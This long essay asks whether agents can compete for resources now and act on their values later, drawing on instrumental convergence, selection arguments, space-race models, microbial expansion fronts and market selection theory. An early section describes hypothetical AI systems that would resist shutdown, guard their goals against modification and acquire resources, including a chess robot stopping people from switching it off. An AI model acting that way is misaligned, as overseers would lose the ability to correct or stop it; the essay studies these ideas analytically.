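# Competing for resources now and acting on one's values later

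## The argument that competition need not erode values

People, firms, states and species compete for land, money, energy and followers, and the winners have the most influence over what happens next. Several philosophers and economists worry that this competition erodes values over time. If kindness, art or leisure uses resources, competitors who do without it have more left for growth, and they may eventually own most of the world. Other writers think this worry is mistaken, at least for some kinds of competitors, because they can use deferral, which means accumulating resources first and spending them later on what they value. For example, someone who cares about art can neglect it for a while, gather as much as their rivals do, and spend it on art once the contest is over.

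Whether deferral works depends on whether an agent with given values can keep its share of resources through a long competition, and whether it will still hold those values when the time comes to spend the resources. An agent here is anything that acts for the sake of aims, such as a person, a family over several generations, a church, a company, a state or a machine. An agent can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other. A charity that never touches its endowment may grow richer every decade but end up in the hands of people who want something else, while a devout sect may keep its faith but dwindle to a few farms.

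### What nearly every aim requires

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants as a means to something else. Friendship or the glory of God may be terminal values, while money is instrumental for nearly everybody. The case for deferral starts from the fact that agents whose terminal values have nothing in common often have very similar instrumental ones.

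The sharpest statements of this argument come from writing about artificial intelligence, where one cannot assume that the agent wants anything a human would want. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot that cares only about chess. Its goal doesn't mention survival or power, but it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it is off, and a reason to get more computing power, because that would improve its play. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) observed that an agent that acquires resources early can also use them for longer and keep others from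 getting them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some instrumental values raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, better reasoning, better technology, more resources and unchanged final goals. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner craving. People with very different plans all have reason to fill in a tax return, for example, without having a drive to do so.

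Even an agent with narrow aims can have reason to expand widely. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. If expanding into space takes few enough resources, the agent would still benefit from harvesting the rest of the cosmos, because it could use the surplus to defend the planet and calculate better ways of running it.

Half of the case for deferral depends on the agent's goals staying unchanged. An agent is more likely to bring about what it now wants if it goes on wanting it. Omohundro gives the example of a book lover who, through an accident or a malicious suggestion, acquires the goal of burning books. By the book lover's current values, that is about the worst thing that could happen, worse than losing most of the library. A sensible agent does, however, revise its instrumental aims whenever it learns something.

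This argument has some formal support. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study an agent whose intrinsic desires are drawn at random, and found that instrumental rationality still biases its choices towards preserving those desires. This bias is weaker than the near-universal drive Omohundro described, but it is in the same direction.

Omohundro and Bostrom list exceptions to the tendency of agents to preserve their goals, and several of these arise in competition. An agent may deliberately acquire a desire for revenge, because rivals who can see it will be less likely to attack. It may come to value keeping its promises for their own sake, so that partners will trust it. Omohundro adds that a very poor system might accept payment for altering its goals to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated one would rather have its conquerors rewrite part of its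 goals than destroy it. So the reason to keep one's goals is strongest for a secure agent and weaker for one that is losing or has to bargain.

Bostrom also cautioned that the reasoning about resources applies most clearly to an agent without serious rivals. Agents who compete with others of similar power may find further expansion not worthwhile, and a late starter may find that others have taken everything. He thought these strategic complications were poorly understood. Convergence makes it likely that very different agents will want the same things, but it does not show how they will fare when they fight over them.

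### The case that selection strips values away

Bostrom (2004) had examined the competition itself eight years earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagines human minds running as software, able to copy themselves and to hire specialised mental modules from one another. A mind that outsources its arithmetic, then its use of language, and finally its decision-making gets more done than one that insists on thinking for itself. Minds that keep doing their own thinking enjoy it, but they are less efficient and lose ground over time. The result may be an immensely rich and complex economy with nobody conscious in it. In a milder version, the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive drudgery, because play, love and conversation no longer help them compete. Bostrom does not predict either outcome. He wanted to challenge the assumption that evolution, having produced minds and music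 so far, will continue in the same direction.

In these scenarios, the agents who keep their consciousness and their hobbies, whom Bostrom calls eudaemonic, can lose in two ways. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive without their numbers falling while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom considers the second outcome a disaster too, because others use up resources that could have supported far more good lives. Someone who only wants one small community to survive could reasonably disagree.

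Competition can erode values without any exotic technology. Suppose two bakeries on the same street both close on Sundays. One begins to open and takes some of the other's customers, so the other has to follow. A year later, each has its old share of the trade, but neither owner has Sundays free. If the same happens with everything a competitor could give up to gain an advantage, eventually only what helps to win remains. In practice, several things slow the process. Rich competitors can afford some waste, exhausted bakers make bad bread, customers sometimes care how a shop treats its staff, and towns pass laws on opening hours. But these circumstances protect values only while they last.

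Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the large-scale version an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The historical model is the spread of farming. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies had larger populations and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Foragers had to move, die or start farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the foragers they displaced, and no one ever decided that humanity should switch to farming.

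Assadi argues that such stories feel remote today because of two conditions that may not last. Average wealth is far above subsistence, which leaves room for choices that bring no competitive advantage, but growth may be unable to keep it there indefinitely. Technology also changes so quickly that no institution suited to one level of it has time to displace the others before the next level arrives. If growth and invention slow down, selection will again have time to take effect. Assadi sees three ways to avoid this: a world government, very strong coordination between powers, or defences so good that a community can ignore its competitors.

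The bakers and the foragers both lost a way of living, but it is less clear that their terminal values changed. The baker still wants Sundays off and would take them again if the rival shop closed. A forager who took up farming may still have loved their children and feared the same gods. Assadi's example of space colonisation is more troubling. Agents who want to use the resources of space for anything besides reproducing gradually lose out to agents who only reproduce and claim more space, and their values disappear with them.

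### The reply from deferral

Some writers on the long-run future think that this last step is wrong. Suppose two groups settle an archipelago. The gardeners want to cover the islands with gardens, and the breeders want as many descendants as possible. If the gardeners spend their first century planting the first island, the breeders will take all the others. But gardeners who think ahead will raise large families, build ships, and claim and guard islands, or strike a bargain with the breeders that stops the race. They will plant once all the islands are taken and their own are safe. During the expansion, an observer could hardly tell the two groups apart. Selection acts on what competitors do, so if both groups do the same things, it cannot favor one group's values over the other's.

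Let R be the resources an agent holds at some final date T, and let v(R) be how much good those resources do by the agent's own terminal values. The reply depends on the assumptions that v always rises with R and that the agent cares about nothing that happens before T. The best plan is then whichever one produces the largest R, and the exact shape of v does not matter. Two agents with different values and the same opportunities will choose the same plan, their holdings will grow by the same factor, and their shares of the total will not change. A group that starts with 10 per cent of all resources and grows a thousandfold alongside everyone else still has 10 per cent, and a thousand times as much to spend.

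When plans have uncertain results, the shape of v matters again. An agent for whom the first million does nearly all the good will refuse gambles that an agent who values every million equally would accept. The two then behave differently long before T, so selection can favor one over the other.

On this view, Bostrom's knitters lose because they knit during the contest. A mind that loved knitting just as much could outsource every task that was profitable to outsource, and knit afterwards. Bostrom noted that people in ordinary markets already invest first and consume later, without the state taxing investment to keep consumption from dying out, so eudaemonic agents might do the same. But he gave three reasons for doubt. Property rights may fail, in which case the more productive side will take more than it loses. The eudaemonic agents, or their offspring, may stop being eudaemonic. And if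 the survival of their way of life is a public good, each person who wants it may leave others to pay for it, so it disappears even though everyone would have contributed to a common fund.

Theft is much less of a worry for agents who really do defer acting on their values. Bostrom expects eudaemonic agents to lose resources because they are less productive, and they are less productive because they already live as they wish. Agents who postpone living that way can put as many resources into defense as their competitors. Deferral doesn't solve the other two problems, and it makes changes of heart more dangerous because the outcome depends on what the agent wants at the end.

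If agents can compete for resources now and act on their values later, the evolutionary record is puzzling. Evolution has produced many creatures that want food, sex and status for their own sake, and there is no sign of a species that pursued these for a million years only as a means to something else. Defenders of deferral offer two explanations.

One explanation for the link between succeeding in competition and wanting to succeed is that animals do not plan for distant outcomes. A squirrel has urges directed at near-term results, and selection could make squirrels multiply only by giving them urges that happened to have that effect. Humans are at best a partial exception. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted to maximise his offspring would donate as much as possible to sperm banks, and that most men do not, because they have no great desire for reproductive success in the abstract.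 This supports the explanation that evolution gave people more immediate desires, which led to reproduction well enough before there were contraceptives. On this account, the link exists because the competitors are short-sighted, and it would not apply to an agent that could plan.

The other explanation is that values are copied badly. Parents cannot pass their values to their children intact, and what a great-grandmother cared about has only a faint effect on what her descendants do with her money. Organisations have the same problem, because a foundation can grow only by hiring, and its working values drift towards those of the people available to hire. Selection can build only on traits that pass reliably from one generation to the next, and the disposition to gather resources now for a particular distant aim has never been one of them. That might change. Despite giving gloomy examples,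 Assadi notes that advanced artificial systems might store complicated values with digital error correction, would not have to age or die, and could return to an earlier state if their goals had drifted. Defenders of deferral expect selection among such agents to favour patience rather than any particular terminal value.

Short-sightedness is a convincing explanation for squirrels but a shakier one for organisations. Organisations that like expansion for its own sake seem to expand readily, while those that would expand only as a means find it hard to do so without compromising their values. Defenders of the argument treat this as a defect of human organisations that better-built agents would not share. But it could also be true of agents in general, in which case wanting growth for its own sake is a real advantage, and agents that want it will slowly gain on those that want growth only as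 a means. It is hard to tell from history which reading is right because, by the defenders' own account, very few agents have both planned far ahead and copied their values faithfully.

### What has to be true of the agent

The reply therefore covers an agent only when six conditions hold.

- The agent plans far ahead and acts on the plan. A group can fail here even if all its members share the goal, because each may leave the saving to the rest.
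- Its values can wait. Someone who cares how people live during the competition, or who refuses to lie in order to win, cannot make up the loss afterwards.
- It is patient enough, in the sense of giving later outcomes enough weight against earlier ones. Gardeners who prefer a small garden this year to a large one in a century will spend early and fall behind those who save.
- Its goals last. Heirs, new recruits or the habits of a long contest may change what the agent wants before it has spent anything.
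- Its rivals have no winning moves that it cannot copy, which is roughly what writers on the subject call the strategy-stealing assumption. A rival that wants only to grow might burn, for the sake of speed, the very resources that the agent needs to keep.
- A time to spend arrives. If the contest never slackens, whoever stops to plant a garden loses the island, and the agent may end up like some of the survivors in Bostrom's account, who stay competitive only by suppressing what they care about for ever.

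## Measuring what a competitive disadvantage costs over time

An agent that puts off nearly all spending on its values usually still gives up some resources for them while it competes. It may give a little to charity, turn down some dishonest contracts, or spend money on making sure its successors share its values. Rivals who do none of this grow slightly faster. How much the agent loses depends on whether the cost comes once or every year, and on how long the competition lasts.

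### One-off and recurring costs

Suppose two families each own farmland worth a million pounds and reinvest their earnings at 5 per cent a year. If a fire costs one family 100,000 pounds, that family is left with nine-tenths of what the other has. Their wealth then grows at the same rate, so a century later the family that had the fire still has nine-tenths as much as the other.

Now suppose that there is no fire, but one family gives away 2 per cent of its income every year. Its income is 5 per cent of its wealth, so the gifts slow its growth by 0.1 percentage points, to 4.9 per cent. This difference between the two growth rates is the growth gap, g, and it compounds. After T years,

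ratio of holdings = starting ratio × e^(−gT),

where e is about 2.718. With g at 0.001, the generous family has 0.90 of what the other has after 100 years, 0.37 after 1,000 years and 0.00005 after 10,000. It grows richer the whole time. It becomes poor only by comparison, which matters if both families want something in fixed supply, such as land.

The formula depends only on the product of g and T, so a gap one-tenth as large leads to the same relative loss in ten times the time. The table shows how much the slower-growing party has relative to the faster one when both start with the same amount.

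| Growth gap per year | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.37 | 0.00005 | practically nothing |
| 0.1 points | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 points | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 points | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A recurring cost does this damage only if it grows along with the agent's wealth. In the first year, 2 per cent of the family's income is 1,000 pounds. If the family fixes its gift at 1,000 pounds a year for ever, it could pay for all the gifts by setting aside 20,000 pounds at the start, which would earn 1,000 pounds a year at 5 per cent. The gifts then cost the same as a one-off loss of 2 per cent, however long the competition lasts. So a church that has to keep one shrine in repair can compete for a very long time, while one that gives away a fixed fraction of its income falls further behind every century.

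Luck can hide a small gap for a long time. Suppose the difference between the families' growth rates averages 0.1 percentage points but swings by about 10 points from year to year. The cumulative effect of the gap grows in proportion to time, while that of the random swings grows with the square root of time, so for roughly the first 10,000 years chance matters more than generosity in deciding which family is ahead. The effect of the gap would show much sooner among thousands of such families.

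The formula also assumes that the gap stays constant and that there is always room to grow. If the gap changes, one adds up each year's gap instead of multiplying a single gap by the number of years. If the land runs out, the generous family stops falling further behind, as long as nobody can take what it already has.

### A race across the universe

Space settlement is the extreme case, because the contest could last for billions of years. Suppose the gardeners now want to fill star systems with happy lives, and they set out at about the same time as a neighbouring civilisation of "locusts". Locusts care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible, and have no further use for what they take. Optimists about deferral think the gardeners would do almost exactly as well as the locusts.

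The fastest settlers would probably be automatic probes that land, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies on. Such a probe needs engines, shielding, a factory and a very large library of engineering and astronomical data. Instructions for what to do after the race might add a billionth to the library, which is itself only a small part of what the probe must carry and build. The optimists put the total loss of speed at roughly a trillionth. By the time the locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the gardeners would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days' travel near the speed of light. Differences in the spacing of stars, or a few unlucky collisions, would cause a larger gap than that.

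According to *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a study of how fast an advanced civilisation could spread, over a billion light-years, travelling faster by one part in a billion makes up for starting a year late. By that reckoning, gardeners who argue for a year before launching lose about a hundred times as much, over 10 billion light-years, as they lose by carrying their goals with them. The figure of a trillionth for that second loss is a guess, and it covers only the storage of instructions. Gardeners who insist on taking living passengers, or who stop to check that every new colony still shares their aims, would lose far more.

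The optimists' argument also depends on the race ending. If open space went on forever, any lasting speed penalty would eventually become too large a disadvantage. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede too quickly for any ship to catch them. Sandberg puts the limit at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years, for travel at the speed of light, and less for slower ships. A probe that sets off at half the speed of light and never refuels can reach about 1.2 billion parsecs, and one that stops every billion years to speed up again can reach about 2.3 billion.

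The gardeners can therefore stop racing once someone has claimed the last reachable galaxies. Those in regions far behind the frontier can stop earlier, once nothing they send could catch up in time to help. The wait could last billions of years, but it may be easier to build self-control into a probe than to find a person who would wait that long. The optimists rely on error-correcting copies to keep the probes' goals intact.

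### Why the frontier may burn what it reaches

Hanson (1998) had reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, using an economic model of the same race. Ships, which Hanson calls seeds, travel between oases such as star systems. Whoever arrives first gets the oasis, because nobody can enforce property rights over places no one has reached. Each colony chooses how long to grow before launching new ships, how fast and tough to make them, and how far to send them. Colonists differ in their values, or their values can change, and no central authority controls them.

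Suppose that each colony at the leading edge founded two new colonies on average. Some colonists could then launch sooner or fly further, found fewer colonies, and still overtake the leaders. This can go on until, on average, only one of the ships each leading colony launches survives to found another colony. The leaders then use all of their enormous growth at each stop to keep up speed. They would also give up many ships to make the rest tougher. If the danger per light-year is constant, a million ships that face half that danger are as useful to them as a trillion ordinary ships.

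Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists use up the resources that can support rapid growth and leave those that are slow to exploit, perhaps including most starlight. Colonists who fall behind but still have their ancestors' preferences chase the frontier instead of settling down, which leaves room for slower settlers with other preferences. Hanson allows for later waves that use what the first wave ignored, and notes that a wave travelling at 79 per cent of the first one's speed would reach about half its volume.

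The gardeners' plan is consistent with much of this model. At the frontier they behave as Hanson's colonists do, and selection there can act against their plan only through the tiny disadvantage of carrying it. Hanson expects the colonists behind the frontier to go on wanting what it rewarded, while the optimists expect them to remember that they were competing for the sake of something else.

Sandberg points out that the ships in Hanson's model make short hops, so there are many generations in which selection can change the colonists. If probes can fly directly from one galaxy to another, there are far fewer generations. Even so, Hanson's result does not require many lineages to drop their plans. One that does, and burns all its resources for speed, could come to lead the frontier if burning them makes enough difference.

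### How a fast front surrounds a slow one

Biologists have studied the same kind of race in colonies of microbes, which spread outwards over a dish and compete mainly at the edge. In *Life at the front of an expanding population*, Hallatschek and Nelson (2008) modelled a faster-growing mutant that appears on a straight front. Its territory widens into a wedge as the front advances. If the mutant spreads 1 per cent faster than its neighbours, each side of the wedge slants outwards by about 8 degrees, so a small difference in speed has a large effect on territory.

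The case of a round colony is in *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies* (2012). Both strains have to arrive at any point on their shared border at the same moment. The slower strain gets there by growing straight out from the centre, while the faster one grows along the border, which is a longer way. The border therefore slants just enough for the extra distance to cancel the extra speed. On a round colony, a line that always slants at the same angle is a logarithmic spiral. If the faster strain is faster by a fraction s, then by the time the colony has grown from radius R₀ to radius r, the border has turned through an angle of

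√(s(2 + s)) × ln(r/R₀)

radians. The slower strain has a border on each side, and the two borders turn towards each other. When they meet, the faster strain has closed around the slower one, which keeps what it holds but can't expand any further.

The researchers tested this on baker's yeast, using a mutant that grew roughly a fifth faster because it had lost its mating system, which slows growth. Once the colonies were growing steadily, spirals fitted the borders very closely. Different experiments, including ordinary competition in liquid, gave mostly consistent measurements of the mutant's advantage.

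Two civilisations that start about 10 light-years apart and spread for 10 billion light-years expand roughly a billionfold. The next table applies the formula to a slower side that begins with half of the front.

| Speed penalty | Turn of each border | Slower side's final share of the front |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | meets the other border early | none, after about 65,000-fold growth |
| 0.1 per cent | 53 degrees | 20 per cent |
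| 0.01 per cent | 17 degrees | 41 per cent |
| one millionth | 1.7 degrees | 49 per cent |
| one trillionth | 0.002 degrees | 50 per cent |

On these figures, the optimists are right that a speed penalty of a trillionth matters little, and the same would be true of a millionth. But a civilisation that starts with half the front and is 1 per cent slower runs out of room after about 650,000 light-years and ends up with at most a few billionths of the final area.

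Chance also protects the slower side from rivals with very small advantages. Hallatschek and Nelson found that random fluctuations at a straight front usually eliminate a faster strain while its territory is still narrow. In their model, a strain that is faster by a trillionth must occupy a stretch of front 100,000 times as wide as one that is faster by 1 per cent before its advantage reliably outweighs chance.

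The universe differs from a dish of yeast in ways that could help either side. It has three dimensions, and *Survival Probabilities at Spherical Frontiers* (2014) describes the faster strain's territory in that case as a cone with spiralling sides instead of a wedge. Matter is clumped into galaxies, so ships cross long gaps and the front is uneven. Space is expanding, which stops the race at a certain distance and so favours the slower side. Civilisations also vary their speed. Sandberg gives an example in which one group heads straight for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A second group, with a quarter of the resources, would take 361 years if it set off directly, but it arrives after 214 by first gathering material nearby and then launching faster ships.

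The most important difference is that yeast has to grow around its rival, while a ship may be able to fly straight past. *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies* also has a formula for two colonies that start some distance apart. The formula uses straight-line distances from each starting point, so it suits ships better than yeast, which can't grow straight through a rival's territory. By this formula, the faster side closes around the slower after the slower has travelled the starting distance divided by the penalty, s. With a 10-light-year separation and a 1 per cent penalty, that is only 1,000 light-years. With a penalty of a trillionth, it is 10 trillion light-years, hundreds of times further than any ship can go. The gardeners are therefore still safe at a trillionth, but they would not be at a penalty much above a billionth.

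If both sides start from the same place, neither has a head start in any direction, and Sandberg concludes that the group with more resources can take everything by sending the same probes to the same targets slightly faster. This is a problem for the simple version of the case for deferral, in which a group that copies its rivals keeps its share. Here a group with 49 per cent of the resources could copy every move and end up with nothing. It might still do well by launching in secret or concentrating on fewer targets. The larger group also loses its advantage once both sides' ships reach the maximum possible speed.

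### Rivals who want to burn everything

The optimists' figure of one trillionth is the disadvantage of carrying a plan, and it assumes that the gardeners otherwise act as the locusts do. Critics reply that they wouldn't, because locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner, while gardeners would usually refuse because they want to live in galaxies. The first line of the table shows the effect of a 1 per cent penalty on the gardeners. If they copied the locusts in everything, they would protect their share of the territory but have nothing left to garden.

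The gardeners also cannot negotiate with the locusts, who have no reason to agree to slow down because rapid consumption is what they want. If the gardeners' rivals instead wanted to cover the universe with paperclips, both sides would gain from an agreement to slow down, since neither would want to waste galaxies on speed.

One reply is that the gardeners would burn a lot too. Early in the race, burning a galaxy for speed may bring in many more galaxies later, so the gardeners should do it for the same reason a farmer sows grain instead of eating it. They would act differently from the locusts only when burning a galaxy would bring in less than a galaxy's worth of resources. That happens more often as the universe fills up, and by then much of it already has owners. This narrows the gap between the two sides, but by how much depends on how much extra speed comes from burning a galaxy.

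Physics suggests that extra launch energy adds little speed to probes already travelling close to the speed of light. Sandberg considers a civilisation that turns a fraction f of its material into probes and converts the rest, with perfect efficiency, into energy to launch them. The probes' speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, is √(1 − f²). With a tenth of the material in probes, they travel at 99.5 per cent of the speed of light. With a hundredth, they travel at 99.995 per cent, so the civilisation gives up nine-tenths of its probes to go half a per cent faster. Dust and radiation set further limits. A cube-shaped probe a metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent of the speed of light, though a long, thin one could go faster.

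Reaching even a very high speed does not take much territory. The most extreme speed Sandberg considers would require material from a region only 464 times as wide as the one needed to reach 87 per cent of the speed of light, and a single solar system has enough resources to reach that lower speed. Sandberg concludes that powering the expansion takes a very small part of the resources it reaches. Once the gardeners' ships are close to the physical limit, the locusts gain almost nothing by burning another galaxy.

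This is the best answer to the critics, but it has gaps. A speed advantage of half a per cent is still enough for the faster side to surround the slower one over a billionfold expansion, so the gardeners have to nearly match the locusts' speed. If ships can fly past occupied territory, even much smaller differences matter. Sandberg also names two situations in which it would be rational to use up almost any amount of material. One is a route so dangerous that probes could get through only if huge numbers were sent. The other is a contest at the speed limit, where each extra probe adds another chance of arriving first.

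It is also unclear how likely locusts are. Critics of deferral can pick whichever possible values would compete best against gardeners, but few people have a motive to build something that wants only to consume. A more plausible danger is a civilisation that starts with other aims and gradually comes to value growth for its own sake. How bad a universe full of locusts would be is also uncertain. They would need great intelligence to build ships and outwit one another, and if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, many of them would have experiences. It is a separate question whether those experiences would be worth having in a world of permanent struggle.

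### Attack and defence

So far we have assumed that each side keeps whatever galaxies it reaches first. If locusts can also conquer settled galaxies, the gardeners can never safely stop arming. The locusts would enjoy this arms race, but the gardeners might never get to garden.

Several writers think that conquest over such distances would be very hard. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that an invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives. It can't count on friendly equipment there, so it must carry fuel for braking, and it needs still more fuel at the start to accelerate that fuel. By Sandberg's figures, a ship with a perfect engine must weigh at least 3.7 times as much as its cargo to stop from 87 per cent of the speed of light. For a fusion rocket, Sandberg's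 formula gives about 64,000 times. Peaceful settlers have to brake too, but they don't face defenders with a galaxy's worth of material.

Sandberg adds that the owners of a galaxy could destroy its resources rather than hand them over. An invader who expected this would stay away, because it could only lose material by attacking. The threat is believable when the owners would lose everything anyway. It should deter locusts who want fuel for further growth, but not an attacker who only wants the owners gone.

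Other writers expect attackers to have the advantage. *Colder Wars* argues that mutual deterrence would fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. Weapons meant only to destroy do not need to brake, and they give little warning: a projectile sent from 10 light-years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light arrives about five weeks after the light from its launch. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that conflict in space favours whichever side takes the initiative, and that the best defence is an immediate counterattack. Kleitz adds that deterrence and arms control could still keep the peace between states.

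These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different distances and aims. In orbit around the Earth, everything is close together and moves fast, so a first strike can do great damage. Between galaxies, an attacker has to send its forces across millions of light-years against an owner who has had time to prepare and spread out. Destroying a target is also much easier than capturing it, and locusts who want to grow have to capture things. On balance, the case for easy defence therefore looks strongest for the contest that worries the gardeners, though this is a judgement about weapons that nobody has built.

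If that judgement is right, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and a fairly short period of expansion decides who owns what for billions of years. Wiblin, who presented Millidge's analysis on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, suggested that this might therefore matter for decisions in the relatively near future. However, even gardeners who could defend their galaxies perfectly would lose the race for unclaimed ones if the locusts' ships were sufficiently faster.

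Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident that locusts could neither conquer nor outrun the gardeners, and thinks that nearly all of the future's value would be lost if they could do either. That person should expect to lose about a fifth of that value by leaving locusts alone, which is enough to make prevention attractive. But the other powers would have to stop anyone from creating such agents, or stop the agents from launching. This could require very intrusive control over everybody and might produce a tyranny or a stagnant world instead.

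Any such agreement has to come early. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that the character of future colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era. Sandberg expects little waste from the expansion itself, but warns that nobody can enforce rules across such distances, so groups that lose contact before agreeing on good rules could still waste an enormous amount.

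## Comparing patience: which savers survive in economic models

An agent's patience largely determines how much of its resources it spends each year, and so how fast its resources grow. Economists have worked out what happens when people with different degrees of patience save, spend and trade for a very long time. Their main result is the closest thing to a theorem behind the case for deferral. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that in a certain kind of market, only patience and accurate beliefs determine who keeps a share of the economy, regardless of what people enjoy.

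Chicago economists had argued since the 1950s that people who misjudge the world lose money in markets to people who judge it well. Blume and Easley wanted to know when this is true, and were not thinking about the survival of values.

### A market in which anyone can bet on anything

A simple model has a fixed number of traders who live for ever. In each period they receive income, consume part of their wealth and invest the rest. Then one of several possible states of the world occurs, such as a wet season or a dry one. Markets are complete if traders can buy or sell a claim on each possible state. The simplest such claim, an Arrow security, pays one unit if a particular state occurs next period and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks a dry season is more likely than the price implies can buy the claim on it, and one who thinks it is less likely can sell that claim.

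The traders differ in their payoff functions, discount factors and beliefs. A trader's payoff function gives how much good a certain amount of consumption does by the trader's own standards. Consumption can be any spending on what the trader values, such as concerts, temples or hospitals. The discount factor, β, is between 0 and 1. With a β of 0.96, a payoff next period counts 0.96 times as much as the same payoff now. Each trader also has beliefs about how likely the states are.

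Relative entropy measures how far those beliefs are from the truth. If the true probability of state s is p(s) and the trader believes it is q(s), then

I = Σ p(s) × ln(p(s)/q(s)),

where the sum runs over all the states. I is zero if the trader is right about everything and positive otherwise. The trader's survival index is

ln β − I.

Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, which means that the trader's consumption shrinks towards zero.

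*Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, a survey of this research by Blume and Easley (2008), gives an example in which payoffs are the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling adds the same amount to the payoff. Each period, such a trader consumes a fraction 1 − β of their wealth, where β is their discount factor, and divides the rest among the claims in proportion to their beliefs. All traders face the same prices, so prices cancel out when one compares two traders' wealth, leaving only their discount factors and the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

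The traders in that example are equally patient, but the same arithmetic applies when they are not. Suppose two traders bet on a coin they both know is fair, and their discount factors are 0.96 and 0.95. The first spends 4 per cent of their wealth each period and the second spends 5 per cent. The ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's therefore grows by a factor of 0.96/0.95 each period, reaching about 2.85 times its starting value after 100 periods and about 35,000 times after 1,000.

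Now suppose the patient trader wrongly believes that heads has a 60 per cent chance. Compared with knowing the true odds, this mistake multiplies their wealth by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, after each head and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, after each tail. One of each leaves them with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of what they would have had, a loss of about 2 per cent a toss. The mistake lowers the logarithm of their wealth by an average of 0.020 a period, while their extra patience raises it by only 0.0105, so the accurate trader wins despite being less patient. A belief of about 57 per cent would have cancelled the advantage of patience.

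The table compares four traders who start with equal wealth, on a run of 100 tosses with 50 heads.

| Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Survival index | Wealth compared with the first trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 50 per cent | −0.041 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 50 per cent | −0.051 | 0.35 |
| 0.96 | 60 per cent | −0.061 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 60 per cent | −0.030 | 2.8 |

The last trader is wrong about the coin but patient enough to beat everyone else. As this trader comes to own nearly everything, the price of a bet on heads settles at 60 per cent, because the traders who know better have almost no money left to bet with.

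The number of heads varies from run to run, so when the traders in the second and third rows compete, chance matters more than their indices for roughly the first 400 tosses.

### Why tastes drop out

The proof starts from the fact that, in complete markets, people trade until nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Consider one possible history of the world up to period t. Let P be the probability that a trader gave to that history, and let u′(c) be the trader's marginal utility, which is the extra payoff from consuming slightly more. Once trading is over, the product

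β^t × P × u′(c)

must be the same for all traders, apart from a fixed weight for each that reflects their initial wealth. If it were too high for one trader, that trader could buy a little more consumption in that history from somebody else, and both would be better off. Comparing traders 1 and 2 gives

u₂′(c₂)/u₁′(c₁) = constant × (β₁/β₂)^t × P₁/P₂.

If we take the logarithm of both sides and divide by t, the law of large numbers implies that the right-hand side approaches the first trader's survival index minus the second's as t grows. If the first trader's index is higher, the ratio of the second trader's marginal utility to the first's grows without limit. The first trader's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because that would take unlimited consumption and the economy produces only a limited amount. So the second trader's marginal utility must rise without limit, which happens only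 if their consumption falls towards zero.

The argument relies on only a few assumptions about what the traders want: more consumption is always better, each additional unit adds less than the one before, and someone with almost nothing would give almost anything for a little more. Someone who spends on concerts and someone who spends on building temples can both meet these assumptions.

The shape of the payoff function does affect how fast the loser disappears. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a formula for two equally patient investors, one of whom misjudges economic growth. The mistaken investor falls behind at a rate of e²/(2σ²γ), where e is the error in the growth forecast, σ measures how much growth varies, and γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If e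 is half a percentage point, σ is 3 points and γ is 5, the mistaken investor's consumption takes about 250 years to halve relative to the other's. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) also found selection against mistaken beliefs "excessively slow" when the model used realistic numbers.

### What copying a rival protects

*The Market Organism*, a working paper by Blume and Easley (2006), shows that if two surviving traders have the same discount factor and the same beliefs, the ratio of their marginal utilities never changes. Each one's consumption therefore always stays within fixed multiples of the other's, however different their tastes. This bears on deferral because the gardeners plan to keep up with the breeders in the same way, by saving as much and making the same bets.

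Being as good at betting as a rival protects a trader's wealth much less than making the same bets as the rival. Suppose two equally patient traders bet on a fair coin, and one believes the chance of heads is 60 per cent while the other believes it is 40 per cent. They have the same survival index, but every head multiplies the first trader's wealth relative to the second's by 1.5, and every tail divides it by 1.5. Over a long enough time, each trader will repeatedly go from owning almost everything to owning almost nothing and back. Blume and Easley found that with four or more possible states, a trader can tie for the highest index and still vanish if the trader's beliefs lie between the rivals' beliefs.

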